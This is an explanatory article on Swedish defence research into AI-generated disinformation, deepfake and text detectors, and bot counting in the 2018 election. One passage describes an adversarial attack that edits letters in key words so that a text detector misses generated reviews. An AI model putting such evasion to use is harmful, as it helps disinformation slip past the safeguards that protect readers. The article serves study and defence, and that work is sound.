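# Swedish Defence Research Agency (FOI) research on AI-enabled information influence and deepfakes

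## FOI, the Psychological Defence Agency and the questions they study

The Swedish Defence Research Agency (Totalförsvarets forskningsinstitut, FOI) is a government research institute under Sweden's Ministry of Defence, with headquarters in Kista, in northern Stockholm. Its research ranges from chemical and nuclear weapons to sensors, IT security and security policy. Some of its researchers also study the open internet, including automated accounts in political debate, AI-generated text and images, online hate and extremist propaganda. Much of this work bears on information influence, or attempts by foreign powers or other foreign actors to steer opinions, behaviour or decisions by manipulating information. Since 2022, the Psychological Defence Agency (Myndigheten för psykologiskt försvar, MPF), not FOI, has had the job of stopping such attempts.

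### FOI's task, money and publications

The government sets FOI's task by an ordinance published in the Swedish Code of Statutes (Svensk författningssamling). The current version, Svensk författningssamling's *Förordning med instruktion för Totalförsvarets forskningsinstitut* (2024), requires FOI to do research, develop methods and technology and carry out inquiries for the "total defence", Sweden's combined military and civil preparation for war. It has separate clauses on chemical, biological and nuclear threats, arms control and security policy, but does not mention psychological defence, information influence or AI. The ordinance therefore does not specifically require FOI to study bots and generated text, and this work must rest either on the general task or on a clause that lets the agency do other research.

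FOI's research depends a good deal on who pays for it. The budget bill for 2026, Regeringen's *Utgiftsområde 6* (2025), lists FOI's appropriation separately from the money for defence research and technology development (FoT). FOI may also charge fees, which it sets itself. PreventionWeb, a United Nations site on disaster risk, describes FOI as an "assignment-based authority" with customers. These include other agencies and the Ministry of Defence. The Security Service, the signals intelligence agency and military intelligence jointly ordered a study of 70 espionage cases in Europe, according to Nordic Defence Sector's *Espionage in Europe becomes more complex*. The ministry ordered a framework for judging China's military strength, which the same outlet covered in *New framework for analyzing Chinese military*.

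FOI's papers in scientific journals and at peer-reviewed conferences have passed review by referees from outside the agency. COKI's *Swedish Defence Research Agency*, a page of open-access statistics, shows about 4,100 academic publications from 2000 to 2025, 28% of them free to read. FOI also issues numbered reports and shorter memos in its own name. The ordinance requires the agency to pay attention to integrity, relevance and scientific quality in its research, but it doesn't prescribe any form of review, so readers of a report or memo have to judge its method from the text.

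*Information pollution during health-related crises* (Colde, Östevik and colleagues, 2020) is a memo of about a dozen pages that takes the Swedish information environment during the coronavirus crisis as its case. It is dated 7 May 2020, only eight weeks after the World Health Organization declared a pandemic. The cover sheet gives the FoT research area as "none", and the memo belonged to a project on terrorism and extremism, which shows that FOI can study false information under a budget for another subject.

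FOI also conducts defence intelligence under a 2000 law. Commenting on an inquiry into a new civilian foreign intelligence service, FOI (2025) agreed that it has leading expertise in several research fields that intelligence work draws on. Its staff may therefore know things about foreign influence that FOI never publishes.

### The Psychological Defence Agency and its limit to foreign actors

Sweden built up a psychological defence in the 1950s, mainly against Soviet propaganda, and let it shrink after the Cold War. Psykförsvarsutredningen's *En ny myndighet för att stärka det psykologiska försvaret* (2020), the report of a government inquiry led by Anders Danielsson, proposed a new agency in May 2020. Two FOI researchers, Gudrun Persson and Niklas Rossbach, assisted the inquiry. Regeringen's *Inrättande av Myndigheten för psykologiskt försvar* (2021), issued on 18 March 2021, gave the terms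 of reference for setting up the Psychological Defence Agency (MPF). On the same day, in Regeringen's *Uppdrag till Myndigheten för samhällsskydd och beredskap* (2021), the government told the Civil Contingencies Agency (MSB) to prepare to hand over its tasks on information influence, so MPF's operational work comes from MSB and not from FOI.

The new agency opened on 1 January 2022, when its ordinance, Svensk författningssamling's *Förordning med instruktion för Myndigheten för psykologiskt försvar* (2021), took effect. It leads the coordination of psychological defence across Swedish agencies and other bodies. It must identify and analyse malign information influence against Sweden, and be able to help those who must respond. Since 1 December 2025, under an amendment, Svensk författningssamling's *Förordning om ändring i förordningen (2021:936) med instruktion* (2025), its listed tasks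 have also included following, commissioning and passing on research, and taking part in the agencies' joint work to protect elections.

In 2025, MPF had 86 staff and costs of 172 million kronor, according to its annual report, *Årsredovisning 2025* (2026). Its analysts follow open sources in near real time. They sent the government 37 written reports that year, 12 of them on special themes, mostly influence on other countries' elections. MPF also helped Swedish agencies and other bodies to respond about twenty times.

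MPF counts something as malign information influence only if a foreign actor is behind it and intends to do harm or to affect Swedish perceptions, decisions and behaviour. Its website adds that the influence must be deliberately misleading, aim to undermine open debate, and disrupt the way society works. A Swede who posts falsehoods or threats without foreign involvement falls outside this definition. The EU's corresponding term is foreign information manipulation and interference, or FIMI. FFI, Norway's defence research institute, used that term when it took MPF as its main example of how a country might organise its defence against such influence.

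A computer program can examine what an account posts, how often, and whether it repeats other accounts, but it cannot determine from the posts who pays the author or what the author intends. This limit affects everything FOI has measured. It also applies to coordinated inauthentic behaviour, in which accounts act together under false or misleading identities, because a party's youth wing could do this as well as a foreign intelligence service. Classifying suspicious behaviour as information influence in MPF's sense therefore requires evidence about the actor.

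The government recognised this in its first national strategy for psychological defence, *Nationell strategi för psykologiskt försvar*, which the Ministry of Defence issued in 2026. The government wants MPF to develop AI-based tools for collecting and analysing open-source material, and the intelligence agencies to contribute what they know so that analysts can explain what the influence means. The strategy's six goals for 2030 include strengthening the public's will to defend the country, the media's preparedness and international cooperation.

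The government mentions FOI twice in the strategy. It describes FOI's research as part of the scientific environment that psychological defence needs, along with the research institute for psychological defence in Lund, and it lists FOI among the intelligence agencies that map external threats. But FOI is not one of the four agencies with special assignments under the strategy, which are MPF, the Armed Forces, the civil defence agency and the conscription agency. FOI also has no seat on the coordination council that MPF leads, although the council can call in others when it needs them.

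### Documented links between the two agencies

MPF has an obvious reason to buy research. It does none of its own, MPF (2025) explained in a slide presentation, and has about 12 million kronor a year for research grants and some 5 million for shorter studies. (The website speaks of "conducting research", which presumably covers the work it pays for and the analyses its staff write.)

In 2025, MPF financed 17 studies at a total cost of 7.1 million kronor. FOI carried out two of them, one on the Chinese diaspora and one on the image of Sweden. MPF listed the studies by subject, without individual costs. The two FOI studies are the clearest formal link between the agencies, though neither subject suggests that FOI tested detectors or counted bots.

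FOI received none of the 12.1 million kronor in larger research grants that MPF paid out in 2025. The money went to ten projects, with 4.2 million for the institute in Lund and 900,000 for an Uppsala University project on AI-based simulations. Eligibility does not seem to be the reason, since MPF (2026) accepts main applicants from a university, an institute or the equivalent, provided they hold a doctorate.

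When MPF began to build a more data-driven analysis in 2025, the research institute RISE helped it to understand, test and develop AI applications. MPF's account of that work does not mention FOI, which is surprising because FOI researchers have used machine learning on Swedish social media. MPF also does not list FOI as a co-organiser of its conferences and seminars that year, and it mentions no joint report. These accounts cover only 2025, so the two agencies may have worked together earlier. However, MPF cannot have commissioned FOI's best-known bot study, from 2018, because MPF did not yet exist.

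### Terms and measures

In FOI's study of the 2018 election, a bot is an account that behaves automatically, whether software or a person runs it. This definition is broader than everyday usage, so someone who pastes the same link every ten minutes all day may count as a bot. Calling an account a bot does not imply that a foreign state is behind it or that its messages are false. A deepfake is a realistic image, sound recording or video made with generative AI, often to imitate a real person.

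To find many such things, researchers train a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples to sort new items into categories. For example, people might first label a few thousand accounts as "bot" or "not bot". The program then looks for features that separate the two groups, such as posting frequency or account age, and uses them to classify unlabelled accounts. It will wrongly flag some genuine accounts and miss some bots. Precision measures the first kind of error and is the share of flagged accounts that really are bots. Recall measures the second and is the share of all the bots that the program finds.

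Suppose a researcher has 1,000 accounts and knows that 50 of them are bots. The classifier gives this result:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Bots | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Other accounts | 40 | 910 | 950 |

The program flags 80 accounts and is right about 40, so its precision is 40/80, or 50%. It finds 40 of the 50 bots, so its recall is 40/50, or 80%. It sorts 950 of the 1,000 accounts correctly, or 95%, but a program that never flagged anything would score the same.

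Precision also depends on how rare the bots are. If the same classifier, with the same error rates, is run on 10,000 accounts that again include 50 bots, it still finds 40 of them. But it now wrongly flags about 419 of the 9,950 ordinary accounts (4.2%), and precision drops to about 9%. A classifier with high precision on a test set in which half the items are bots may therefore have low precision on a platform where one account in 200 is a bot.

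Another question is how well a classifier generalises to material from sources that were absent from its training data. It may learn patterns specific to one forum, language or text generator and perform poorly on others. People who make bots or deepfakes can also change their methods once a detector is in use. The most useful performance figures come from tests on sources the classifier was not trained on.

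### What FOI's kinds of study can show

Laboratory tests of detectors offer the most control because the researcher knows which texts or images a machine made and can compute precision and recall exactly. The results hold for the generators, languages and topics tested, but they do not show how much generated material circulates in Sweden. A research review, such as the one FOI published in 2026, can compare many such tests to show whether a finding holds across different data, but it has the same gaps as the studies it covers.

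Measuring live accounts, as in the 2018 bot study, comes closer to what MPF needs to know. It can show how many accounts behave automatically, what they post about and whether their share rises before an election. But no one knows for certain which accounts on a live platform are automated, so the researchers have to label a sample by their own judgement, and any error in the classifier passes into the count. Even a perfect count would not show who ran the accounts or whether they changed any voter's mind.

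Automated analysis of hateful and extremist text, the field of the computer scientist Lisa Kaati, can cover far more posts than any team could read, and can compare forums or track changes over the years. However, two careful people may disagree about whether a sarcastic remark is hateful, and a classifier trained on one person's labels will reproduce that person's judgements. Such studies describe language and do not establish whether a writer will act on it. The writers may well be Swedes with no foreign backing, which would put them outside MPF's definition.

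FOI has also studied how people in Sweden view psychological defence, in Ola Svenonius's report *Varning – desinformation!* ("Warning: disinformation!", 2022). MPF now has its own surveys. For *Opinioner 2025* (2025), the Karlstad firm Attityd asked about security, defence, source criticism and misleading information. In another, MPF's Citizen Survey 2025, 58% of respondents saw information influence as a concrete threat, according to Nordic Defence Sector's *Information influence perceived as the greatest threat*. Such surveys measure concern, which can rise after news coverage even if the number of foreign campaigns stays the same.

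## Tests of whether generated text and images can be detected

In GovInsider's interview *How Sweden is fighting deep fakes*, which seems to date from 2019, FOI research director Joel Brynielsson explained why a defence institute would study deepfakes. He said a synthetic image can show a riot that never happened. He was also studying content altered to mislead a computer, so that an intelligence system misclassifies or misses it. Brynielsson thought the Armed Forces spread their money over too many small projects, and he wanted a long-term plan that treated deepfakes as one of the big problems.

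In 2021, FOI researchers Johan Sabel and Fredrik Johansson tested existing detectors on generated faces, and Harald Stiff and Johansson tested them on generated text. Sabel and Stiff also tested detectors on images and text from Twitter for a paper in NATO proceedings.

### Synthetic faces

In *On the Robustness and Generalizability of Face Synthesis Detection Methods*, Sabel and Johansson used portraits of nonexistent people generated by ProGAN, StyleGAN and StyleGAN2. All three are generative adversarial networks (GANs), a type of image generator that learns to imitate a collection of photographs. The real faces came from two public collections, CelebA-HQ and FFHQ. Each of the five sources supplied 30,000 images, 9,000 of them for the final test. Sabel and Johansson cropped every picture around the head because real photographs tend to have more detailed backgrounds, which a detector might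 have used to tell them from generated images.

The tests compared three detectors. The first looks for the "fingerprint" that each GAN seems to leave in its images. The second, Xception, is a general image classifier that was trained further on faces. The third, ForensicTransfer, turns an image into two sets of features, one meant to respond to real images and the other to synthetic images, and classifies the image by which set responds more.

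All three detectors were close to perfect on new images from familiar sources. Noise, blur, compression and shrinking, some of which occur whenever people upload pictures to social media, only slightly reduced the fingerprint detector's accuracy. The other two lost more accuracy, but training on similarly damaged images restored Xception's and improved ForensicTransfer's considerably.

Sabel and Johansson then tested the detectors on real and synthetic images from sources not used in training. In most earlier studies, at least some of the real images had been familiar from training. For example, a detector trained on CelebA-HQ and StyleGAN now had to separate FFHQ from ProGAN. Over 12 such combinations, average accuracy was 57% for the fingerprint detector, 53% for ForensicTransfer and 45% for Xception, compared with 50% for guessing. Training on damaged images made no consistent difference.

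### Why a near-perfect detector fails on a new source

Accuracy varied widely around the averages. ForensicTransfer was right 99.4% of the time in one combination and 13.4% in another. The lower score is far worse than guessing between two options, which means the detector had learned a difference between them but applied it in reverse.

The likely reason is that a GAN imitates the photographs it was trained on. ProGAN was trained on CelebA-HQ, and both StyleGANs were trained on FFHQ. In the 13.4% case, the detector was trained on real faces from CelebA-HQ and fakes from StyleGAN. It could tell them apart by differences between the two photo collections, such as lighting or framing, without learning any signs of machine generation. A detector that labels anything resembling FFHQ as fake would do very well on more images from those two sources. But the test used real faces from FFHQ and fakes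 from ProGAN, so the same rule would be wrong nearly every time.

This is an inference from the results that Sabel and Johansson do not make themselves, but it fits the numbers well. Four of the 12 combinations contain this reversal, and all three detectors scored below 50% in all four.

A detector can also learn the true traces of one GAN and still fail on images from another, because each GAN leaves different traces. It may then put nearly every image in the same category and get half the answers right. This is roughly what happened when detectors trained on CelebA-HQ and ProGAN images were tested on FFHQ images and images from StyleGAN or StyleGAN2. Results were often better when detectors were trained on one version of StyleGAN and tested on the other, as the two are closely related.

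### The three-image remedy

Sabel and Johansson then fine-tuned detectors trained on FFHQ and ProGAN, using a few images from CelebA-HQ and StyleGAN2. With one training image from each new source, ForensicTransfer reached 75.3% accuracy. With three from each, it reached 96.8%, averaged over ten runs with different images.

The 96.8% applies to one detector and one pair of new sources, which is among the four reversed pairs. AUC is the chance that a detector rates a random fake as more suspicious than a random real image (0.5 is guesswork, 1 is perfect). Before fine-tuning, ForensicTransfer had an AUC of 0.04 on this pair, so it already separated the two sources almost completely, but with the labels swapped. Six images may have been enough to swap them back, which is probably easier than learning to recognise a new generator from scratch.

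Fine-tuning also requires images known to come from the new generator, and real images like those the detector will check. This is possible when analysts have confirmed a few pictures from one network of fake profiles and want to find the rest. On a social media platform, however, a picture could come from any camera or generator. Sabel and Johansson considered it impractical to rely on fine-tuning alone except in clearly defined uses with few sources.

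Fine-tuning also made the detectors worse at detecting images from the sources they had previously been trained on. Mixing some of the old images into the fine-tuning data prevented this, but ForensicTransfer then needed more new images for near-perfect results.

### Generated text

Stiff and Johansson (2021), in *Detecting computer-generated disinformation*, asked similar questions about text detectors, with funding from the Armed Forces' research programme and the EU. They generated texts with two language models, programs that write by repeatedly predicting the next word. Grover produces news articles from details such as a headline, a date and an author's name. They fine-tuned GPT-2, a general model from OpenAI, on tweets, Reddit comments, Yahoo answers and Yelp reviews to produce social media text. For some texts, they added the control methods PPLM and GeDi, which steer the output towards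 a topic or mood, as a propagandist would want to do.

Stiff and Johansson tested a detector built on Grover and three versions of a detector from OpenAI. One of the three was OpenAI's large detector, which they had trained further on news articles, tweets and Reddit comments. In every test set, half the texts were written by humans and half were generated. The table shows the large detector's accuracy before and after the further training.

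| Test texts | OpenAI's large detector | After FOI's fine-tuning |
|---|---:|---:|
| News articles, small Grover | 99.6% | 97.3% |
| News articles, large Grover | 90.9% | 95.3% |
| Yelp reviews, GPT-2 | 91.7% | 90.5% |
| Reddit comments, GPT-2 | 69.3% | 70.0% |
| Tweets, GPT-2 | 66.6% | 82.2% |
| Tweets, GPT-2 steered to be negative by GeDi | 73.7% | 67.0% |
| Tweets from known bot accounts, several generators | 77.6% | 67.8% |
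| Texts from GPT-3, GPT-2's successor | 72.1% | 81.5% |

Length explains much of the difference between news articles and tweets. The articles averaged about 570 words or word pieces and the tweets about 21, so a detector has far less text to examine in a tweet. The table also shows the same problem as the face study. Fine-tuning on one set of tweets raised accuracy on similar tweets by almost 16 percentage points but lowered it by about ten points on tweets from other bots.

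The fine-tuned detector was 82.2% accurate, but its precision drops when generated tweets are rare. If one tweet in 100 were generated, fewer than 6% of the tweets it flagged would be generated. Stiff and Johansson raised accuracy to 98.9% by joining ten tweets from the same source and classifying them together. This works only if an account doesn't mix human-written and generated text.

The researchers also attacked OpenAI's large detector with a program that finds the words that most influence its classification and changes, swaps, adds or deletes letters in them. Altering about 4% of the words in 1,000 generated Yelp reviews reduced the detector's accuracy from 87.4% to 6.9%. The attack requires access to the detector, but the same altered reviews also reduced the accuracy of the fine-tuned version, which the program had not used, from 90.4% to 48.7%. Keeping a detector secret is therefore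 only a partial defence, especially if it is based on a public one.

Stiff and Johansson concluded that the detectors were not accurate enough for practical use, except in limited cases where the attacker is likely to use a public model without modifying it. All their texts were in English. They warned that real operations would use the targets' languages, in which detectors might perform differently, so the English scores cannot be applied to Swedish.

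### FOI's 2026 research review

FOI Memo 9187 is a research review for the Swedish Agency for the Media (Mediemyndigheten), whose tasks include media literacy and protecting children from harmful media. For the review, titled *AI-genererat innehåll och desinformation på sociala medier* ("AI-generated content and disinformation on social media"), Voytiv and Svahn (2026) searched several academic databases for work published between June 2022 and June 2025. The search returned 2,316 hits, including 1,078 duplicates. After checking titles and abstracts and then reading full texts, they kept 70 studies and added 14 reports from outside academic publishing. The review does not cover FOI's own face and text experiments because they predate the search period.

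The research that Voytiv and Svahn found provides little information about Sweden. Only one study came from Sweden and three from Finland, which may be partly because the review covered almost only publications in English. Voytiv and Svahn also note that many detectors were developed for English and may be less accurate in Swedish. Twenty-four of the academic articles used data from Twitter/X, compared with 15 each for Facebook and Instagram and 11 for TikTok, likely in part because Twitter gave researchers free access to its data until February 2023.

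The review says that generative AI has made disinformation faster and cheaper to produce, and possible on a larger scale, without changing the aims or structure of campaigns. This is plausible but poorly supported. The only source cited is a 2022 primer from the American research organisation RAND, and the review does not compare campaigns from before and after the technology spread. It also leaves out research on how content spreads and on its psychological effects, so it can't show whether cheaper campaigns reach or persuade more people.

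Another figure in the memo needs correcting. Voytiv and Svahn write that human reviewers have in some cases judged high-quality deepfakes correctly about 30% of the time. Their source is *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings* (Lewis, Vu and colleagues, 2023), which reports an experiment with 1,093 people in Britain and a single deepfake, of the actor Tom Cruise.

One group watched the deepfake among four genuine clips of Cruise, without any warning, and 32.9% of them noticed something out of the ordinary. In a second group, which saw only genuine clips, 34.1% did. The memo's figure may come from the 32.9%, but that number doesn't measure correct judgements, because many of these people had picked out a genuine clip. A third group knew that at least one of the five clips was a deepfake, and 21.6% of them picked only the deepfake and 45% picked more than one clip.

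Getting all five clips right is much harder than judging one. Someone who was right about 74% of the time on each clip would get all five right about 22% of the time, if the judgements were independent. Among those who picked exactly one clip, 39% chose the deepfake, about twice the rate expected from guessing. Lewis and colleagues therefore showed that people often miss a good deepfake and often suspect genuine videos, but not that they are wrong 70% of the time.

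The media agency published its own response, *Vad säger forskningen om AI och desinformation på sociala medier?* ("What does research say about AI and disinformation on social media?"), by Karlsson, Strandell and Swanström. They found it hard to identify any clear, empirically based consequences of AI-generated content in the material, and acknowledged that the agency had framed the assignment in a way that brought out risks. They also concluded, as the memo leaves unstated, that academic research is too slow for this field, so reports from public agencies and similar bodies will matter more, though these must meet high standards. The memo is itself such a report and supports their point about speed, but a referee might have caught the error in the 30% figure.

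### Deepfakes from the open internet

The memo relies heavily on *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) for its warning that laboratory scores do not carry over to social media. The researchers collected 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images that people had flagged in 2024 as possibly AI-manipulated. Most came through TrueMedia.org, a free checking service for journalists and later the public. The material came from 88 websites and contained 52 languages, though almost 79% of it was in English. Seven people labelled the items by tracing originals, consulting fact-checkers and looking for signs of manipulation, and dropped any they could not settle.

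Free, publicly available detectors performed poorly on this material. The AUC of AASIST, an audio detector, fell from 1.00 on its original test data to 0.43, and that of the best video detector fell from 0.96 to 0.63. Chandra and colleagues report average falls of 50% for video, 48% for audio and 45% for images, although their results table gives about 41% for video. Guessing would score 0.5, so falls of this size remove most of the detectors' advantage over chance.

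Fine-tuning detectors on 60% of the collection improved their accuracy, as it had at FOI. On the rest, the best fine-tuned detectors were 75% accurate for video, 86% for audio and 69% for images. The best commercial detectors reached 78%, 89% and 82% on the whole collection. Fine-tuned audio detectors were about seven percentage points less accurate on other languages than on English, so they may also be less accurate on Swedish recordings.

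The test items were probably harder to classify than average because users had submitted what they found suspicious. When Chandra and colleagues could not determine from sources whether an audio clip was real, they labelled it fake only if it had audible signs of fakery and at least two commercial detectors also rated it fake, which favours commercial detectors. Chandra and colleagues also estimate that human analysts would reach at least 90%, but they base this on how often their own labellers agreed, and labellers can agree on a wrong answer.

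### Detection and labelling in 2026

FOI's finding that no method generalised well without fine-tuning is now too pessimistic for images. *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* (2026) presents a detector called FOX and tests it on images from 14 generators released after December 2024, including Midjourney v7, GPT-Image-2 and Nano Banana Pro. FOX reached an average AUC of 0.934, compared with 0.888 for the best of four other detectors trained on the same data. In FOI's face study, the best average on unfamiliar sources was 0.63. The two studies used different test images, so their figures are not strictly comparable, but the gap is large.

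Older generators are even easier to detect. The detector in *GenShield* (2026) averaged 94.9% accuracy on a benchmark that includes ProGAN and StyleGAN, two of the GANs that FOI used.

The weakness FOI found has shrunk but not disappeared. FOX had an AUC of 0.961 over all 33 generators in its test, so it too did somewhat worse on the newest ones. According to *Where Detectors Fail* (2026), detectors still overfit to the generators in their training data, because that data covers only a small part of what generators can produce. The proposed solution is to use the detector's weak spots to guide a generator towards difficult but realistic images, and then train on those. FOI's remedy also has a successor in *Fleet* (2026), which adapts detectors with a small number of new images.

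A high AUC does not guarantee accurate classification. AUC measures how well a detector ranks images, but a user must also choose the score above which an image counts as fake. In Sabel and Johansson's tests with damaged images, Xception's AUC stayed fairly high while its accuracy dropped, because the threshold no longer suited the images. Benchmark scores also become outdated, because a benchmark reflects the generator versions that existed when it was built (*AIGI-26*, 2026).

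FOI's accuracy figures for detecting generated text are now only of historical interest, because GPT-2 and Grover are so far behind the models of 2026. The reasons for the failures still apply. Tweets are short, and an attacker can fine-tune a model privately or edit its output.

Labelling content avoids the need to recognise the output of every generator. Voytiv and Svahn describe two competing proposals, which are to watermark all generated content or to label only verified real content, for example with data on when and where a camera recorded it. Watermarks depend on the maker's cooperation, which a foreign influence operation has no reason to give, and Voytiv and Svahn add that some models have learned to produce watermarks themselves. Data on origin can help show that a picture is genuine, but many genuine pictures will lack it, so its absence is weak evidence that a picture is fake.

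Labels also work only if the audience trusts whoever issues them, because most people in Lewis and colleagues' experiment could not find the fake on their own even after being warned. Voytiv and Svahn found no established norms for labelling AI-generated content and no empirical case studies of how labelling works in practice.

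## Measuring automated accounts in Swedish political debate

Before the general election of 9 September 2018, Swedish authorities warned repeatedly that foreign powers might interfere. A group at FOI led by Johan Fernquist studied the narrower question of how many of the Twitter accounts discussing the election were bots. FOI released a first report in late August, less than two weeks before the vote. The group's later chapter, *Twitter Bots and the Swedish Election*, in *Open Source Intelligence and Cyber Crime* (2020), edited by Tayebi, Glässer and Skillicorn, covers the period up to the end of September.

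### How FOI counted the bots

For the chapter, the researchers collected tweets in Swedish from 5 March to 30 September 2018 that contained "val2018", "valet2018" or "valet", with or without a hash sign. This gave them 1,005,276 tweets from 70,973 accounts. "Valet" means "the choice" as well as "the election", so some of the tweets probably had nothing to do with politics.

The researchers trained a random forest to separate bots from genuine accounts, because this type of classifier had done best in earlier comparisons. A random forest consists of many decision trees, each of which classifies an account as "bot" or "genuine" by asking a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether it follows more than 500 others or usually waits less than ten seconds between retweets. A program builds each tree by choosing, at each step, the question that best separates the labelled bots from the labelled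 genuine accounts.

A single large decision tree tends to fit its training data too closely and do worse on new accounts. In a random forest, each tree is trained on its own random sample of accounts and is limited to a few randomly picked features at each step. The trees therefore make different mistakes, and the forest classifies an account by their vote.

FOI's forest used 140 features. Some described the profile, such as the number of followers, and others the tweets, such as how varied the wording was and the time between posts. The most informative feature was the number of likes an account had given divided by the number of accounts it followed. The model did not depend on any particular language, which mattered because the researchers trained and tested it on accounts that other teams had collected, many of them Italian.

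| Use | Bots | Genuine | Origin of the accounts |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Training | 647 | 1,367 | Collected in late 2015 and labelled by hand |
| Training | 591 | 1,680 | Bots from a commercial seller; Italian volunteers and regularly active users |
| Training | 355 | 519 | Accounts with roughly 1,000 or 100,000 followers, labelled by four students |
| Test | 991 | 991 | Bots that a candidate for mayor of Rome bought in 2014; users who had answered a question |

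One of the training sets came from the same team as the test set. The two sets had no accounts in common, but the researchers acknowledged that the shared origin might have raised their accuracy. The random forest did better than the other classifiers trained on labelled examples, but a method that looks for groups of accounts with nearly identical sequences of actions beat it on every measure except recall.

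### What the researchers found

The random forest classified about 6% of the accounts as bots, and these had posted 8% of the tweets. By the time the researchers ran it, Twitter had suspended some of the other accounts, most often for spam or a false identity. Counting all the suspended accounts as bots raises the figures to 12% of accounts but only 9% of tweets, because the suspended accounts had posted about 1% of the tweets. Fernquist and his colleagues thought the true figures probably lay in between.

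From July to August, the number of active bots grew by 167% and the number of genuine accounts by 118%, so the ratio of bots to genuine accounts rose by only about 22% (2.67/2.18). It rose by about another 10% from August to September. The researchers thought the growth in bots could signal an attempt to influence opinion. In August, in The Local's *Twitter bots amplify anti-immigration sentiment ahead of Swedish election* (2018), Fernquist had suggested the more ordinary explanation that people become more eager to get their message out as a campaign intensifies.

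To compare what the two groups posted, ten research assistants at Uppsala University coded 1,063 tweets from the weeks before and after the election, 547 from bots and 516 from genuine accounts. The assistants did not know which tweets came from bots. At least two assistants coded each tweet, and the majority decided its category, though the researchers do not report how often the assistants agreed.

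Bots and genuine accounts posted much the same kinds of messages, most often supporting a party and next most often criticising one. Bots supported the Sweden Democrats, a nationalist party critical of immigration, more often than genuine accounts did. They also more often supported the Left Party and criticised the Centre Party. Alternative for Sweden, an anti-immigration party founded that March, received about a quarter of the party support from both groups.

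The researchers also mapped which accounts had retweeted which. Most of the bots had no retweet links to the main network. Within that network, bots were more concentrated among the accounts critical of immigration, but the researchers found no large group of bots that all retweeted a single account. None of the ten most retweeted accounts was classified as a bot, though Twitter had suspended one of them. The suspended accounts formed several small clusters that each retweeted only one account, which looks more like an organised effort to spread messages.

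### How reliable is the 6%?

Half the accounts in the test set were bots, but bots were much rarer on Swedish Twitter, so a larger share of the accounts flagged there would be genuine. Suppose that 3% of the 70,973 accounts were bots, and that the classifier found 95% of them but also flagged 3% of the genuine accounts. It would flag about 2,020 bots and 2,070 genuine accounts. Together these are 5.8% of all accounts, which is close to FOI's result, but about half of them would be genuine. With the same error rates, the classifier's precision on the balanced test set would be 97%.

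The calculation can also start from the 6%. The table shows what that figure would mean at different false alarm rates, again assuming 95% recall.

| Genuine accounts wrongly flagged | Actual share of bots | Flagged accounts that are bots |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% | 5.3% | 84% |
| 3% | 3.3% | 52% |
| 5% | 1.1% | 18% |

The researchers' range of 6% to 12% allows for uncertainty about the suspended accounts but not for genuine accounts misclassified as bots, so the true share could be below 6%. These errors also affect the comparison of political messages. If they are equally common among supporters of all parties, they make bots look more like genuine accounts, and the bots' real preference for the Sweden Democrats would be stronger than measured. But if that party's keenest supporters retweet in a way that looks automated, the errors could produce the measured preference.

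The false alarm rate on Swedish accounts is unknown, and the Italian test set is a poor guide to it. Hays, Schutzman and colleagues (2023), in *Simplistic Collection and Labeling Practices Limit the Utility of Benchmark Datasets*, examined the larger collection that the test set came from. They could separate its bots from its genuine accounts with 98% accuracy by checking whether an account had used the word "earthquake", because the genuine accounts came from a project on natural disasters. FOI's model probably did not look at individual words, but a second yes-or-no question worked about as well. When Hays and colleagues trained random forests on one collection and tested them on another, most did little better than guessing. Those forests had at most four features, so FOI's model, which had 140, may have carried over better.

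Language may also affect how well bot detection works. In *The false positive problem of automatic bot detection in social science research*, Rauchfleisch and Kaiser (2020) tested Botometer, then the most popular bot detector among social scientists. Its AUC was 0.93 for separating American politicians from mostly English-language bots, but only 0.76 for separating German politicians from German bots. They note that FOI's researchers had already indicated that Botometer struggles with tweets in languages other than English, and had reported that their own classifier outperformed it. But that comparison used the Rome test set, so it does not show how well FOI's classifier worked on Swedish accounts.

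The most direct evidence on Swedish accounts comes from *Fantastic bots and where to find them* (Svenaeus, 2020), an Uppsala master's thesis prompted by the publicity around FOI's study. Svenaeus ran five detection methods on three sets of Swedish political accounts, and the share flagged as bots ranged from 0.3% to 51.2%. One set consisted of 238 Swedish politicians' accounts. A random forest with features modelled on FOI's flagged 104 of them as bots, although it had been 96.3% accurate on its own test data. It was trained on purchased fake followers and accounts verified by Twitter, with no ordinary users. FOI's training data were more varied, so its forest may not have failed as badly, but high test accuracy does not rule out a similar failure.

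### Who ran the bots, and did they persuade anyone?

FOI did not investigate who was behind the accounts, and its definition covered accounts run by either software or people. MSB, which was then responsible for countering foreign influence, paid for a separate study of foreign campaigns, conducted by LSE and the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (2018).

FOI did not measure persuasion either. Support on Twitter was a poor guide to the election result. Alternative for Sweden, with its quarter of the party support, did not reach the 4% of votes needed to enter parliament. Svenaeus cites a review of American experiments by Joshua Kalla and David Broockman. Their best estimate was that campaign contact and advertising have zero effect on which candidate voters choose in general elections. The review covers ordinary campaigning in another country, but it is a reason not to assume that retweets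 win votes.

Some of the press coverage went much further. Svenaeus lists ten Swedish news outlets that reported FOI's findings, and quotes one report of fears that an "army of bots" was about to disrupt the election. International media had trouble interpreting one figure. In the August report, which covered almost 600,000 tweets from more than 45,000 accounts, FOI compared two rates and wrote that support for the Sweden Democrats was 40% more common among bots than among genuine accounts. According to The Local, 47% of the bots' party support went to the Sweden Democrats. If FOI's comparison concerned the same measure, the share for genuine accounts was about 34%.

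Bloomberg's *Twitter bots are multiplying to target the Swedish election* (2018) reported the comparison correctly. The Associated Press story, Olsen's *Swedish study notes surge in automated Twitter accounts* (2018), first stated that "40 percent of them are more likely to support" the Sweden Democrats, which turned the comparison into a share of the bots, but it quoted FOI's correct wording further down. The Independent's *Surge in fake Twitter accounts spouting anti-immigrant bile sparks fears* said that about 40% of the bots favoured the party, although its subheading gave the comparison correctly. The summary of SBS's *Sweden fears online election interference* applied the 40% to "Twitter accounts in Sweden" as a whole.

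### Other studies of the 2018 election

Researchers at Oxford and Lund studied the same election without trying to identify bots. For *News and Political Information Consumption in Sweden*, Hedman, Sivnert and colleagues (2018) collected 274,953 tweets from 41,389 users between 8 and 17 August. They measured the share posted by very active accounts, which the Oxford project's earlier work had defined as those posting at least 50 election tweets a day. They found that these accounts posted 6.9% of the tweets that mentioned the Sweden Democrats and 4.3% of those that mentioned the Social Democrats. These shares loosely fit FOI's results, but a tweet that mentions a party may be attacking it.

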